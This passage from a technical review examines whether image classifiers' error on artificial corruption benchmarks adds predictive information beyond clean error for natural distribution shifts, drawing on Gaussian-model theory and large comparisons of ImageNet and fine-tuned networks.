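It also deals with one shift at a time. Extending it to a corruption and a natural shift together shows when corruption error adds information. Let the corruption move the centres along $\Delta_K$ and the natural shift move them along $\Delta_N$. A classifier then strays from its two lines by amounts proportional to $\theta^\top\Delta_K/\|\theta\|$ and $\theta^\top\Delta_N/\|\theta\|$. If the classifiers' weights point evenly in all directions, the correlation between these two amounts is

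$$\Delta_K^\top\Delta_N,$$

the cosine of the angle between the two movements. On the probit scale, this is essentially the partial correlation between corruption error and natural-shift error. It is 1 if the corruption and the natural shift move the pictures in the same direction and 0 if they move them at right angles. For two unrelated directions in 100,000 dimensions, it would typically be about 0.003.

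The theorem fails when the shift depends on the classifiers. Miller and colleagues moved the centres directly against one classifier's weights, and the linear trend no longer held, even though this movement was only 3% as long as the random one. At 90% clean accuracy, such a movement would cut that classifier's shifted accuracy from 81.5% to about 66%. ImageNet-A has a similar dependence because its makers kept the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. The weights can also depend on the shift. A network pretrained on other data may already have trained on pictures like the new ones, which is one reason fine-tuned networks can fall off the line.

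### Why ordinary noise can break the line

Even noise that is equal in every direction can separate classifiers with the same clean error if the clean data vary more in some directions than in others. Let the clean data have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the variance in each direction. Adding noise of variance $\tau^2$ to every number multiplies the variance of a classifier's total by

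$$1 + \frac{\tau^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}.$$

This factor is the same for all classifiers only if $\Sigma$ has equal variance in every direction. Otherwise, it is largest for classifiers that rely on features with little variance within a class.

In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, 490 features had a variance of 0.5 and ten had a variance of 0.005, and noise added 0.125 to each variance. The variance rises 26-fold for a classifier that uses only the ten low-variance features, but by only a quarter for one that uses only the other 490. If both started with 90% accuracy, the first would fall to 60% and the second to 87%. Training tends to favor low-variance features because they are reliable predictors on clean data. The simulated classifiers most robust to the noise were those whose training had kept their weights small.

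Photographs also have features that vary little. Brightness varies a great deal across a whole picture but much less between neighbouring pixels, so equal noise on every pixel mostly obscures fine detail. Miller and colleagues tested whether this matters on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. In one test they added noise that was equal in every direction to the test pictures, and in another they added noise of similar strength with the same covariance as the pictures. The table compares how well clean accuracy explained accuracy on these and other versions of the test set, on the probit scale.

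| Test pictures | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Artificial brightness changes | 0.940 |
| Noise with the covariance of the pictures | 0.93 |
| Equal noise in every direction | 0.44 |

The rise from 0.44 to 0.93 supports the covariance explanation, because the models were the same and the noise was similarly strong. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same networks but measured how often pairs of them gave the same answer. This agreement also followed a line more closely when the noise matched the pictures' covariance.

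The Gaussian model does not explain everything in the table. Miller and colleagues say it does not explain in advance why fog should follow a line and equal noise should not. It also predicts that a classifier with 50% clean accuracy will still have 50% accuracy under any such shift, but the line Baek and colleagues fitted for fog gives about 41%. This difference is unsurprising, because the model has two classes and the fog data has ten. Miller and colleagues also found that every corruption they compared followed a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they did not determine why.

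Some real shifts resemble the unequal case. On Camelyon17, the tissue-slide task, clean accuracy explained only 40% of the variation in accuracy at a new hospital, where models with 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50% to 95%. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and networks may differ in how much they rely on colour. When Miller and colleagues trained networks with random colour changes that mimicked these staining differences, clean accuracy explained 77% of the variation.

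The scatter may also arise because the test set has so few distinct pictures. The test pictures from the new hospital come from only ten slides, so many of them are closely related. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets from altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 pictures, and the $R^2$ of the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.66. No measure of corruption could be expected to predict scatter that arises this way.

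### The same conditions inside deep networks

A deep network is not linear in the pixels, but its last layer is usually a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers, so the theory could apply to those features. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem for clouds of any shape. The line is exact if the shift multiplies all the class centres by one positive number and the covariance by another.

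They then checked this condition in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise changed both the directions of the class centres and the shapes of the covariances. The cosine similarity between clean and noisy features, which is 1 for a pure change of scale, averaged 0.69 for the centres and 0.75 for the covariances. The linear fit between clean accuracy and accuracy under noise was correspondingly poor, with an $R^2$ below 0.4. Among networks with clean accuracies of 92% to 95%, accuracy under noise ranged from 10% to 50%.

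Many networks rescale their internal features using averages and variances stored during training. Kim and colleagues replaced the stored values with ones computed from the noisy images, a step that needs no labels. The cosine similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and $R^2$ rose to 0.99. The change in feature scale predicted a slope of 0.751, and the fitted slope was 0.758.

The close match suggests that the Gaussian account holds at least partly for deep networks. However, Kim and colleagues do not offer a full proof, and each network has its own features, so the theorem does not guarantee that different networks fall on the same line. Adaptation can also make networks predictable without making them robust. On ImageNet images with shot noise, adapted networks followed a tight line but still lost about 40 points of accuracy. For networks like these, corruption error would add almost nothing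 to what clean error already predicts.

### Noise and the distance to the boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, look at noise one picture at a time. Take a picture that a linear classifier gets right, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to each of its values many times over. If a share $e$ of the noisy copies land on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the distance from the original picture to the boundary is

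$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(e).$$

With $s=0.1$ and 1% of copies wrong, the distance to the boundary is about 0.23. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is typically 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far, because the noise adds up over 3,072 values. Nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. A much smaller change aimed straight at the boundary can cause a mistake, so an attacker can fool a classifier with a change that people barely notice.

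To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified each picture 1% of the time, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest mistake. For most pictures, the distance to that mistake was close to the linear prediction. The largest departures came from a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, whose mistakes were farther away than predicted. The formula did not hold for a handwritten-digit network, because training against attacks had made it resist small deliberate changes without making it any better at handling noise.

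Distance to the boundary also explains how noise error could contain information that clean error lacks. Clean error is the share of pictures on the wrong side of the boundary, and noise error also depends on how close the other pictures are to it. In the two round clouds, the distances follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Only $m$ differs between classifiers, and clean error determines it. Real networks can have the same clean error but different distances. Suppose two networks both have 10% clean error, and every picture they get right lies 0.23 from the boundary in one network and 0.10 in the other. Under noise with $s=0.1$, the network with the larger distances would have an error of about 11% and the other about 24%, if the pictures they already got wrong stayed wrong.

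A larger distance to the boundary may not help under a natural shift. Random noise moves a picture only slightly towards the boundary, whereas a new pose or background can move it a long way along features that the classifier uses. Even other corruptions can behave differently from noise. When Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under that noise but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under contrast changes.

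They also found that the file format can change the result. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% when the software applied the noise directly and 10% on the published ImageNet-C pictures, which are JPEG-compressed, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Corruption errors may therefore not be comparable between studies that prepare the pictures differently.

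### What the theory leaves out

The theorems cover linear classifiers, and most evidence that deep networks behave similarly is experimental. Some proofs also cover models that pass the data through a fixed random layer and train only the layer after it. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) derives a linear relation between these models' clean and shifted error, and *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) bounds how far their errors can deviate from the line. In both papers, the models predict numbers instead of classes, and the fixed layer cannot learn which features to use. Learning those features might be what makes networks differ in their reliance on texture or shape.

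Mania and Sra offered an explanation of the lines that does not assume Gaussian data. As Baek and colleagues summarise it, a weaker model rarely gets a picture right when a stronger one gets it wrong. If that remains true after a shift, shifted accuracy has to follow clean accuracy closely. The shape and texture classifiers violate this condition, since each would often be right where the other is wrong.

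A shift can also change how common each class is. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls this label shift when the pictures within each class stay the same. It has no effect in the Gaussian model, where the classifier is equally accurate on both classes, but real classifiers are more accurate on some classes than on others. Suppose one classifier gets 90% of each class right, while another gets 98% of cats and 82% of dogs. Both score 90% when the classes are equally common. If dogs come to make up 80% of the pictures, the first still scores 90% and the second scores 85.2%. When only the class proportions change, the clean error on each class is enough to calculate this in advance, so corruption error adds nothing.

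*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows that for any fixed classifier, linear or not, the change in accuracy depends only on how the shift moves data into or out of the region where the classifier makes mistakes. Two shifts of the same size can have opposite effects, one lowering accuracy and the other raising it. A corruption can therefore match a natural shift in severity and still be a poor stand-in for it.

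### What the theory predicts

Corruption error should add the least to clean error among models that rely on similar features, such as networks trained on the same pictures in similar ways. It should add more when training methods vary and the corruption damages the same features as the natural shift. If the shift damages other features, the partial correlation could be zero or negative. For example, error on blurred images should predict error on blurry photographs better than it predicts error on unusual poses. A single well-chosen corruption may also predict better than an average over 15 types.

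Corruptions also differ in how much information they can add to clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under fog. The remaining 1% is partly sampling error, so accuracy under fog can add little to other predictions. Under noise of equal strength in every direction, clean accuracy left 56% of the variation unexplained. That variation may reflect real differences between networks, but it helps predict accuracy under a natural shift only if the same differences matter there. Accuracy under corruption is more linearly related to clean accuracy on ImageNet, so corruptions may add less in the many studies that use it.

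Sometimes a developer can check whether clean error is likely to be enough before labelling any new pictures. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between networks followed a line when accuracy did, and measuring agreement takes only unlabelled pictures. For fog, the two $R^2$ values were 0.996 and 0.995. On Camelyon17, they were only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, so networks with the same clean error might perform very differently at the new hospital.

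## Comparisons of ready-made ImageNet classifiers

To test whether corruption error adds predictive information to clean error, researchers can save compute by using networks that others have already trained. They measure each network's error on clean, corrupted and naturally shifted images and look for patterns across networks. One study can cover hundreds of networks this way, but it cannot establish how a change in training would affect robustness.

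### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich made an early comparison of this kind, using ImageNet-C but no natural shifts. The table gives some of their results. Lower is better for both mCE and relative mCE, and AlexNet scores 100 on each by definition.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
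| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by nearly a quarter, while relative mCE, which counts only the mistakes that corruption adds, rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE and that robustness itself had barely changed.

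The last four networks in the table do not fit that pattern. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, and relative mCE falls to 80 for ResNeXt-101. So corruption error contains some information that clean error does not. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that it might be the better measure of future progress, but they did not test whether the extra information helps predict robustness to natural shifts.

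Whether ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet also depends on how one adjusts for clean accuracy. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly and about 21% of corrupted ones, averaged over the 15 corruptions. For ResNet-50, the figures are 76.1% and about 39%. ResNet-50 is therefore less robust when measured by percentage points lost (37 against 35), but more robust when measured by the share of clean accuracy it keeps (51% against 37%). Much of the disagreement among later studies comes from adjusting in different ways.

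### 204 classifiers on corruptions and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides, in some cases a billion Instagram images. These counts add up to 194, not 204. The interventions include data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and adversarial training (training on images altered slightly to fool the network).

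Corruptions at various severities account for most of the 213 conditions. There are 20 types, 18 of them in two versions, which makes 38 corruptions in all. One version uses the published, JPEG-compressed image files. The other uses software that Taori and colleagues wrote to corrupt images in memory just before the network processes them.

They compared the average over these corruptions with four natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and the central frames from two collections of video clips, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. The second column below gives the share of variation in accuracy under shift that clean accuracy explained among the standard models, on the logit scale. The third column gives the correlation, among the other models, between effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) under corruption and under the natural shift.

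| Natural shift | $r^2$ of clean accuracy, standard models | Correlation with corruption robustness, other models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Among standard models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 so well that corruption error adds almost nothing. Clean accuracy is the weakest predictor on YTBB-Robust, whose 24 broad categories match ImageNet's classes poorly.

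Among the other models, the correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 0.24, so corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.06 to 0.40 if the roughly 116 models were independent, but they are not, so the true interval is probably wider. On ObjectNet, corruption robustness and effective robustness are unrelated.

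The video results are an exception, with corruption robustness accounting for 37% and 27% of the variation. This may be because video frames are often blurrier and more compressed than photographs, but Taori and colleagues leave the question open. They found no correlation on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, the correlation was 0.35 overall and 0.76 among models with interventions other than adversarial training.

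Their results for individual models show what the 0.24 means in practice. All five networks below have a clean accuracy of about 76%.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, widely used version | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50, baseline for the corruption-trained networks | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 points |
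| ResNet-50, baseline from a study of training with noise | 75.7% | 41.8% | +0.3 points |
| ResNet-50 with two kinds of data augmentation (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 points |
| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 points |

The first three are ordinary ResNet-50s from different sources, yet their effective robustness differs by about a point. Some of this difference is sampling error, since a test set of 10,000 images gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point. The fourth network is 16 points more accurate than these three on corrupted images, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is within their range. The fifth is the most robust on ImageNetV2 but has a much smaller advantage under corruption than the fourth, so choosing among the five by corruption error would select the fourth.

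Corruption error is a better predictor in other comparisons. Two networks in the collection have a clean accuracy just under 80%, but their accuracies on corrupted images are 43.4% and 65.6%. The second also does better on ImageNetV2, with an effective robustness of 0.25 points compared with −1.21 for the first. Corruption error ranks the two correctly, but they differ by 22 points on corrupted images and only about 1.5 points on real photographs.

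Chance accounts for a good part of the variation on ImageNetV2, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.24. That would matter little to someone choosing a model, because the differences to be predicted are so small. Even the Noisy Student network, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, only 1.1 fewer than the 8.6 predicted from its clean accuracy of 88.3%.

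Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) made a smaller comparison at about the same time in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. According to Taori and colleagues, it covered 40 models on the same natural shifts and reached similar conclusions. Djolonga and colleagues found that larger training sets and larger networks made models considerably more robust, and that changing the image resolution alone sometimes helped a good deal. They also built SI-SCORE, a synthetic dataset that varies factors that ImageNet-C does not, such as the object's size and position.

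Changing the resolution can also lower clean error while raising corruption error. In Taori and colleagues' results, adapting a ResNet-50 to a different image size at test time raised its clean accuracy from 77.0% to 79.0% but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 44.7% to 43.3%.

### Which corruptions predict best

An average over many corruptions could hide a few good predictors, so Taori and colleagues also correlated each corruption with each natural shift. The table shows some of the results for the published image files, again using effective robustness and leaving out the standard models. The last row averages over all the corruptions, and its figures differ slightly from the averages given above because the paper reports two sets.

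| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Colour saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
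| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Brightness and saturation are the best predictors on the two photographic sets, and blur is the best on video. Noise is nearly useless on the photographic sets. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise and only one is brightness, so its average is a poor choice for predicting this kind of shift. A single corruption can predict it better, as the theory suggested, but brightness still explains less than a third of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

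These correlations also depend on which version of the corruption is used. For Gaussian blur and ObjectNet, the correlation is 0.40 with the published files and −0.07 with the in-memory version. For brightness, it falls from 0.48 to 0.11. One possible reason is that Taori and colleagues trained some of the networks on the in-memory versions. Those networks may do very well under the exact corruption they trained on without doing better on natural shifts, which would weaken the correlation.

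The mixture of models can even reverse the sign of the correlation. Taori and colleagues also measured accuracy on the worst frame near each central video frame, to see whether small changes between frames cause mistakes. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, robustness to this shift correlates at 0.80 with robustness to JPEG compression, but at −0.64 with robustness to fog and −0.61 with robustness to contrast changes. Adversarially trained networks probably explain much of this pattern. They handle small differences between frames well for their clean accuracy, beating the baseline by 6.7 points on average, but they do worse than usual when contrast changes. Their clean accuracy is so low that they are still poor choices for video. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

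Taori and colleagues warn that even the best predictors need not be causes. Their ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, and the one trained on saturation changes had −0.27, compared with −0.36 for the baseline. These differences are well within the range of ordinary ResNet-50s. Robustness to brightness changes may reflect something else about a network, such as its training data, that also helps with new photographs.

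Training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the central frames of YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. These gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

Controlling for clean accuracy may also explain a conflict with earlier work on video. Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and saturation. Taori and colleagues, who cite that study, found correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 for such corruptions. They compared effective robustness, whereas Gu and colleagues used accuracy under the colour changes, which rises with clean accuracy.

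### Balanced selections of corruptions

Laugros and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They argued that corruption benchmarks predict robustness to natural distribution shift poorly when they contain too many corruptions of the same kind, and that a better selection of corruptions would improve the predictions.

To decide which corruptions are of the same kind, they used an overlapping score. Let $R_c^m$ be the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under corruption $c$. Train one network on clean images only ($m_0$), a second with corruption $c_1$ added ($m_1$) and a third with corruption $c_2$ added ($m_2$). The score is

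$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{m_0}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{m_0}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{m_0}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{m_0}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the improvement from training on the other corruption divided by the improvement from training on the tested one. For example, if training on motion blur brings 60% of the improvement under defocus blur that training on defocus blur does, and the reverse figure is 40%, the score is 0.5.

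Laugros and colleagues computed this score for every pair among 40 corruptions, using small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

The categories were tested by measuring how much accuracy each of 21 ready-made classifiers lost under each corruption. Fifteen of the classifiers had a robustness intervention or extra data, and the other six were plain counterparts. Across the classifiers, accuracy drops under corruptions in the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with only 0.10 for corruptions in different categories. A classifier that loses little accuracy under blur may therefore lose much more under colour changes, so these results give little support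 to the idea of one general robustness to corruption.

Next they generated groups of 1,000 random benchmarks and correlated the average drop on each benchmark with the drop on five natural-shift sets. Benchmarks of six corruptions had a mean correlation of 0.67 when they covered two categories and 0.72 when they covered all six. Benchmarks of 18 corruptions, three from each category, had a mean correlation of 0.75. In benchmarks of 12 corruptions, making the categories very unequal in size lowered the mean correlation from 0.74 to 0.68.

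They picked the 18-corruption benchmark with the least overlap between corruptions in the same category, and called it ImageNet-Syn2Nat. It also averages 0.75. The table compares the 18-corruption benchmarks with two older ones, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P contains sequences of slightly altered images and measures how often a classifier changes its prediction. The last column gives the correlations that Taori and colleagues found using effective robustness.

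| Natural-shift set | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, accuracy drops on the natural set | Balanced selections, accuracy drops | Taori and colleagues, effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.51 to 0.64 | 0.73 | – |
| ImageNet-R | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
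| Mean of the five | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.75 | – |

The balanced selections do better on average, but the older benchmarks do better on ImageNetV2 and slightly better on ObjectNet. The improvement in the mean is also small for a sample of 21 classifiers, in which a single correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably that Laugros and colleagues correlate accuracy drops, and both drops are calculated from clean accuracy. They say that comparing drops requires models with similar clean accuracies and that theirs meet this condition, but their list of models suggests otherwise. Taori and colleagues tested many models with the same names and found clean accuracies of 62.4% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 69.8% for the plain ResNet-18 and 84.2% for the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images.

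Twelve of the 21 models can be matched by name to the results of Taori and colleagues. Among these, clean accuracy correlates at −0.62 with the average drop under corruption, so the more accurate models tend to lose less. Very accurate models also tend to lose less on ImageNetV2. The baseline predicts a loss of 8.6 points at a clean accuracy of 88.3%, compared with the 11 to 14 points that Recht and colleagues found in older models. High clean accuracy can therefore make both drops small in the same models, and the drops would then correlate even if nothing else connected them.

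The table fits this explanation. For both the older benchmarks and the balanced selections, the correlations between accuracy drops are highest on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where clean accuracy explains at least 95% of the variation among standard models.

But if clean accuracy affects all the drops, it is puzzling that corruptions from different categories correlate at only 0.10. Averaging can resolve this. Suppose that one common influence lies behind that 0.10 and that everything else about a corruption is specific to it or its category. Each corruption's drop then correlates with the common influence at only $\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$. For an average of $k$ corruptions from each of $n$ categories, with a correlation of 0.67 within categories, the figure is

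$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1+0.67(k-1)}{k} + 0.10(n-1)\right)}}.$$

The calculation gives 0.48 for a benchmark with three corruptions from each of two categories, 0.63 for one corruption from each of six, and 0.68 for three from each of six. Laugros and colleagues found that the benchmarks' correlations with natural shifts followed the same order. Balanced benchmarks may do better because averaging cancels the effects specific to each corruption and leaves what the corruptions share. The calculation cannot show whether the shared part is general robustness, clean accuracy or some of both.

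Laugros and colleagues also include plain networks, which Taori and colleagues leave out of their correlations. With only 21 models, a few very strong ones have a large effect on the results. Laugros and colleagues do not report whether the advantage of balanced benchmarks remains after controlling for clean accuracy. If it did, the case for these benchmarks would be stronger.

### 326 newer models

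Both studies predate most of the networks in use today. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers. These included many transformers, which process an image as a set of interacting patches, and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

Two of their nine measures are relevant here. The corruption ratio is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. The out-of-domain ratio is the geometric mean of the accuracies on five other test sets, each divided by clean accuracy. Only two of those sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, are natural shifts. The other three contain images in altered styles, edge drawings and silhouettes, so the out-of-domain ratio partly measures robustness to artificial changes.

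Hesse and colleagues conclude that most of their measures improve together, except calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and the number of parameters. For the two ratios, this is weak evidence that they add information beyond clean accuracy, because they share a denominator and a ratio can still rise with clean accuracy, as it did from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

Their comparisons of matched groups are more informative. Each row below gives the average for the first group and then for the second.

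| Comparison | Models per group | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio | Out-of-domain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, transformers | 46 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.62 |
| Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, on a larger version | 14 | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Transformers trained on ImageNet, on a larger version | 16 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.61, 0.69 |
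| Ordinary training, self-supervised pretraining with full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.58, 0.73 |
| Ordinary training, adversarial training | 11 | 0.82, 0.74 | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.63 |
| Ordinary training, semi-supervised training | 13 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.58, 0.45 | 0.59, 0.59 |
| Standard models, vision-language models | 24 | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.56, 1.00 |

The first row is the best evidence for corruption error. Convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNet, have the same average clean accuracy as the transformers, but the transformers do better on both ratios. One could therefore have picked the better group from corruption error but not from clean error. Hesse and colleagues matched the groups by size but advise caution because they could not control for every other difference in training.

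In the next three rows, larger training sets and self-supervised pretraining (learning first from unlabelled images) raise the corruption ratio. The out-of-domain ratio also rises in two of the three cases, but clean accuracy rises in all three. For adversarial training, the two ratios move in opposite directions, although neither difference is statistically significant.

Some of the corruption results are hard to believe. Semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images, appears to lower the corruption ratio from 0.58 to 0.45. But in Taori and colleagues' results, a semi-supervised ResNet-50 keeps 63% of its accuracy under corruption, compared with 55% for an ordinary one. The corruption ratio of 0.06 that Hesse and colleagues report for 19 networks trained with a modern 600-epoch recipe is even harder to believe. These networks have a clean accuracy of 80%, so they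 would classify only about 5% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 21% for AlexNet.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe makes networks fit the training distribution too closely, but a mismatch in how the evaluation prepared the images seems at least as likely an explanation. Shorter versions of the recipe give similar figures, so the problem could affect as many as 57 of the 326 models. These models also have low out-of-domain ratios, so including them would make the two ratios appear more closely related.

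In the study, corruption error fails most clearly as a predictor for vision-language models. Multiplying each group's average ratio by its average clean accuracy roughly estimates its accuracy on the shifted images. By this estimate, the standard models score about 50% on corrupted images and the vision-language models about 44%, but on the out-of-domain sets the standard models score about 45% and the vision-language models about 74%. Ranking the two groups by either clean error or corruption error would have put the standard models first.

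## The study of 31,000 fine-tuned networks

Among standard ImageNet models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet so well that corruption error can add little to the prediction. Wenzel and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them (continued their training) on other datasets, and measured their errors on 172 combinations of training data and shifted test data. Clean error was a far weaker predictor for these networks, but corruption error still added almost nothing to it.

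### Networks, datasets and corruptions

Three of the nine architectures are convolutional networks, three are transformers, and three mix information across the image with simpler layers. For each architecture and dataset, Wenzel and colleagues tried two learning rates, two training lengths (10 or 100 passes through the data) and two ways of fine-tuning (the whole network or only its last layer). They also compared standard augmentation with two methods that alter the training images at random, RandAugment and AugMix.

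These choices give 24 versions of each network. Wenzel and colleagues trained each version on the full dataset, on at most 100 images per class, and on at most 10 images per class, which makes 23,328 networks. A wider preliminary search for good learning rates and training lengths probably accounts for most of the rest of the 31,000. The project used the equivalent of 17 years on one graphics processor.

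The 36 datasets form ten tasks. Datasets in the same task have the same classes but come from different sources, and each pair has one dataset for fine-tuning and another for testing. The table gives average errors for DeiT, the best transformer overall. It also gives the pattern Wenzel and colleagues found when they plotted natural-shift accuracy against clean accuracy for all the architectures.

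| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Clean error | Natural-shift error | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 12 | 3.3% | 33.3% | Rising line or vertical band |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 12 | 11.8% | 32.8% | Rising line or vertical band |
| DomainNet | Six styles of picture | 30 | 31.6% | 70.3% | Rising line |
| Office-Home | Everyday objects in four styles | 12 | 13.1% | 34.1% | Rising line |
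| SVIRO | Simulated interiors of ten car models | 90 | 1.4% | 21.9% | Vertical band |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 12 | 12.7% | 66.1% | Flat line or shapeless cloud |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides | 1 | 2.2% | 15.6% | Vertical band |
| FMoW | Satellite images | 1 | 46.8% | 54.3% | Rising line |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras | 1 | 27.5% | 28.9% | Rising line |
| RxRx1 | Microscope images of cells | 1 | 92.5% | 93.9% | Rising line |

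Wenzel and colleagues measured corruption error by applying 17 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, at five severities, to the clean test images of each dataset.

Some of these shifts are natural only in a loose sense. Wenzel and colleagues label each dataset as real or artificial, and artificial includes drawings and simulations. Both datasets are artificial in 118 of the 172 pairs, mostly because of SVIRO, and both are real in only 30. This is less of a problem than it sounds because of how they average the results.

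### From 172 pairs to one score

To measure how well clean error predicts natural-shift error, Wenzel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take one pair, such as fine-tuning on clip art and testing on photographs, and collect the networks that they fine-tuned on the clip art.
2. They rank these networks by clean error, rank them again by error on the photographs, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation). It equals 1 whenever the two errors put the networks in the same order, even if the relation between them is curved.
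3. They repeat this for every pair, average the correlations within each task, and give the ten tasks equal weight.

If $\rho_i(A,B)$ is the rank correlation between measures $A$ and $B$ in pair $i$, and task $T$ contains $|T|$ pairs, the score is

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{T}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\rho_i(A,B).$$

The equal weights matter because SVIRO supplies 90 pairs, more than half of the total. Together, those pairs count only as much in the average as the single pair in Camelyon17. Pairs with real pictures on both sides therefore make up about 62% of the score, although they are only 17% of the pairs.

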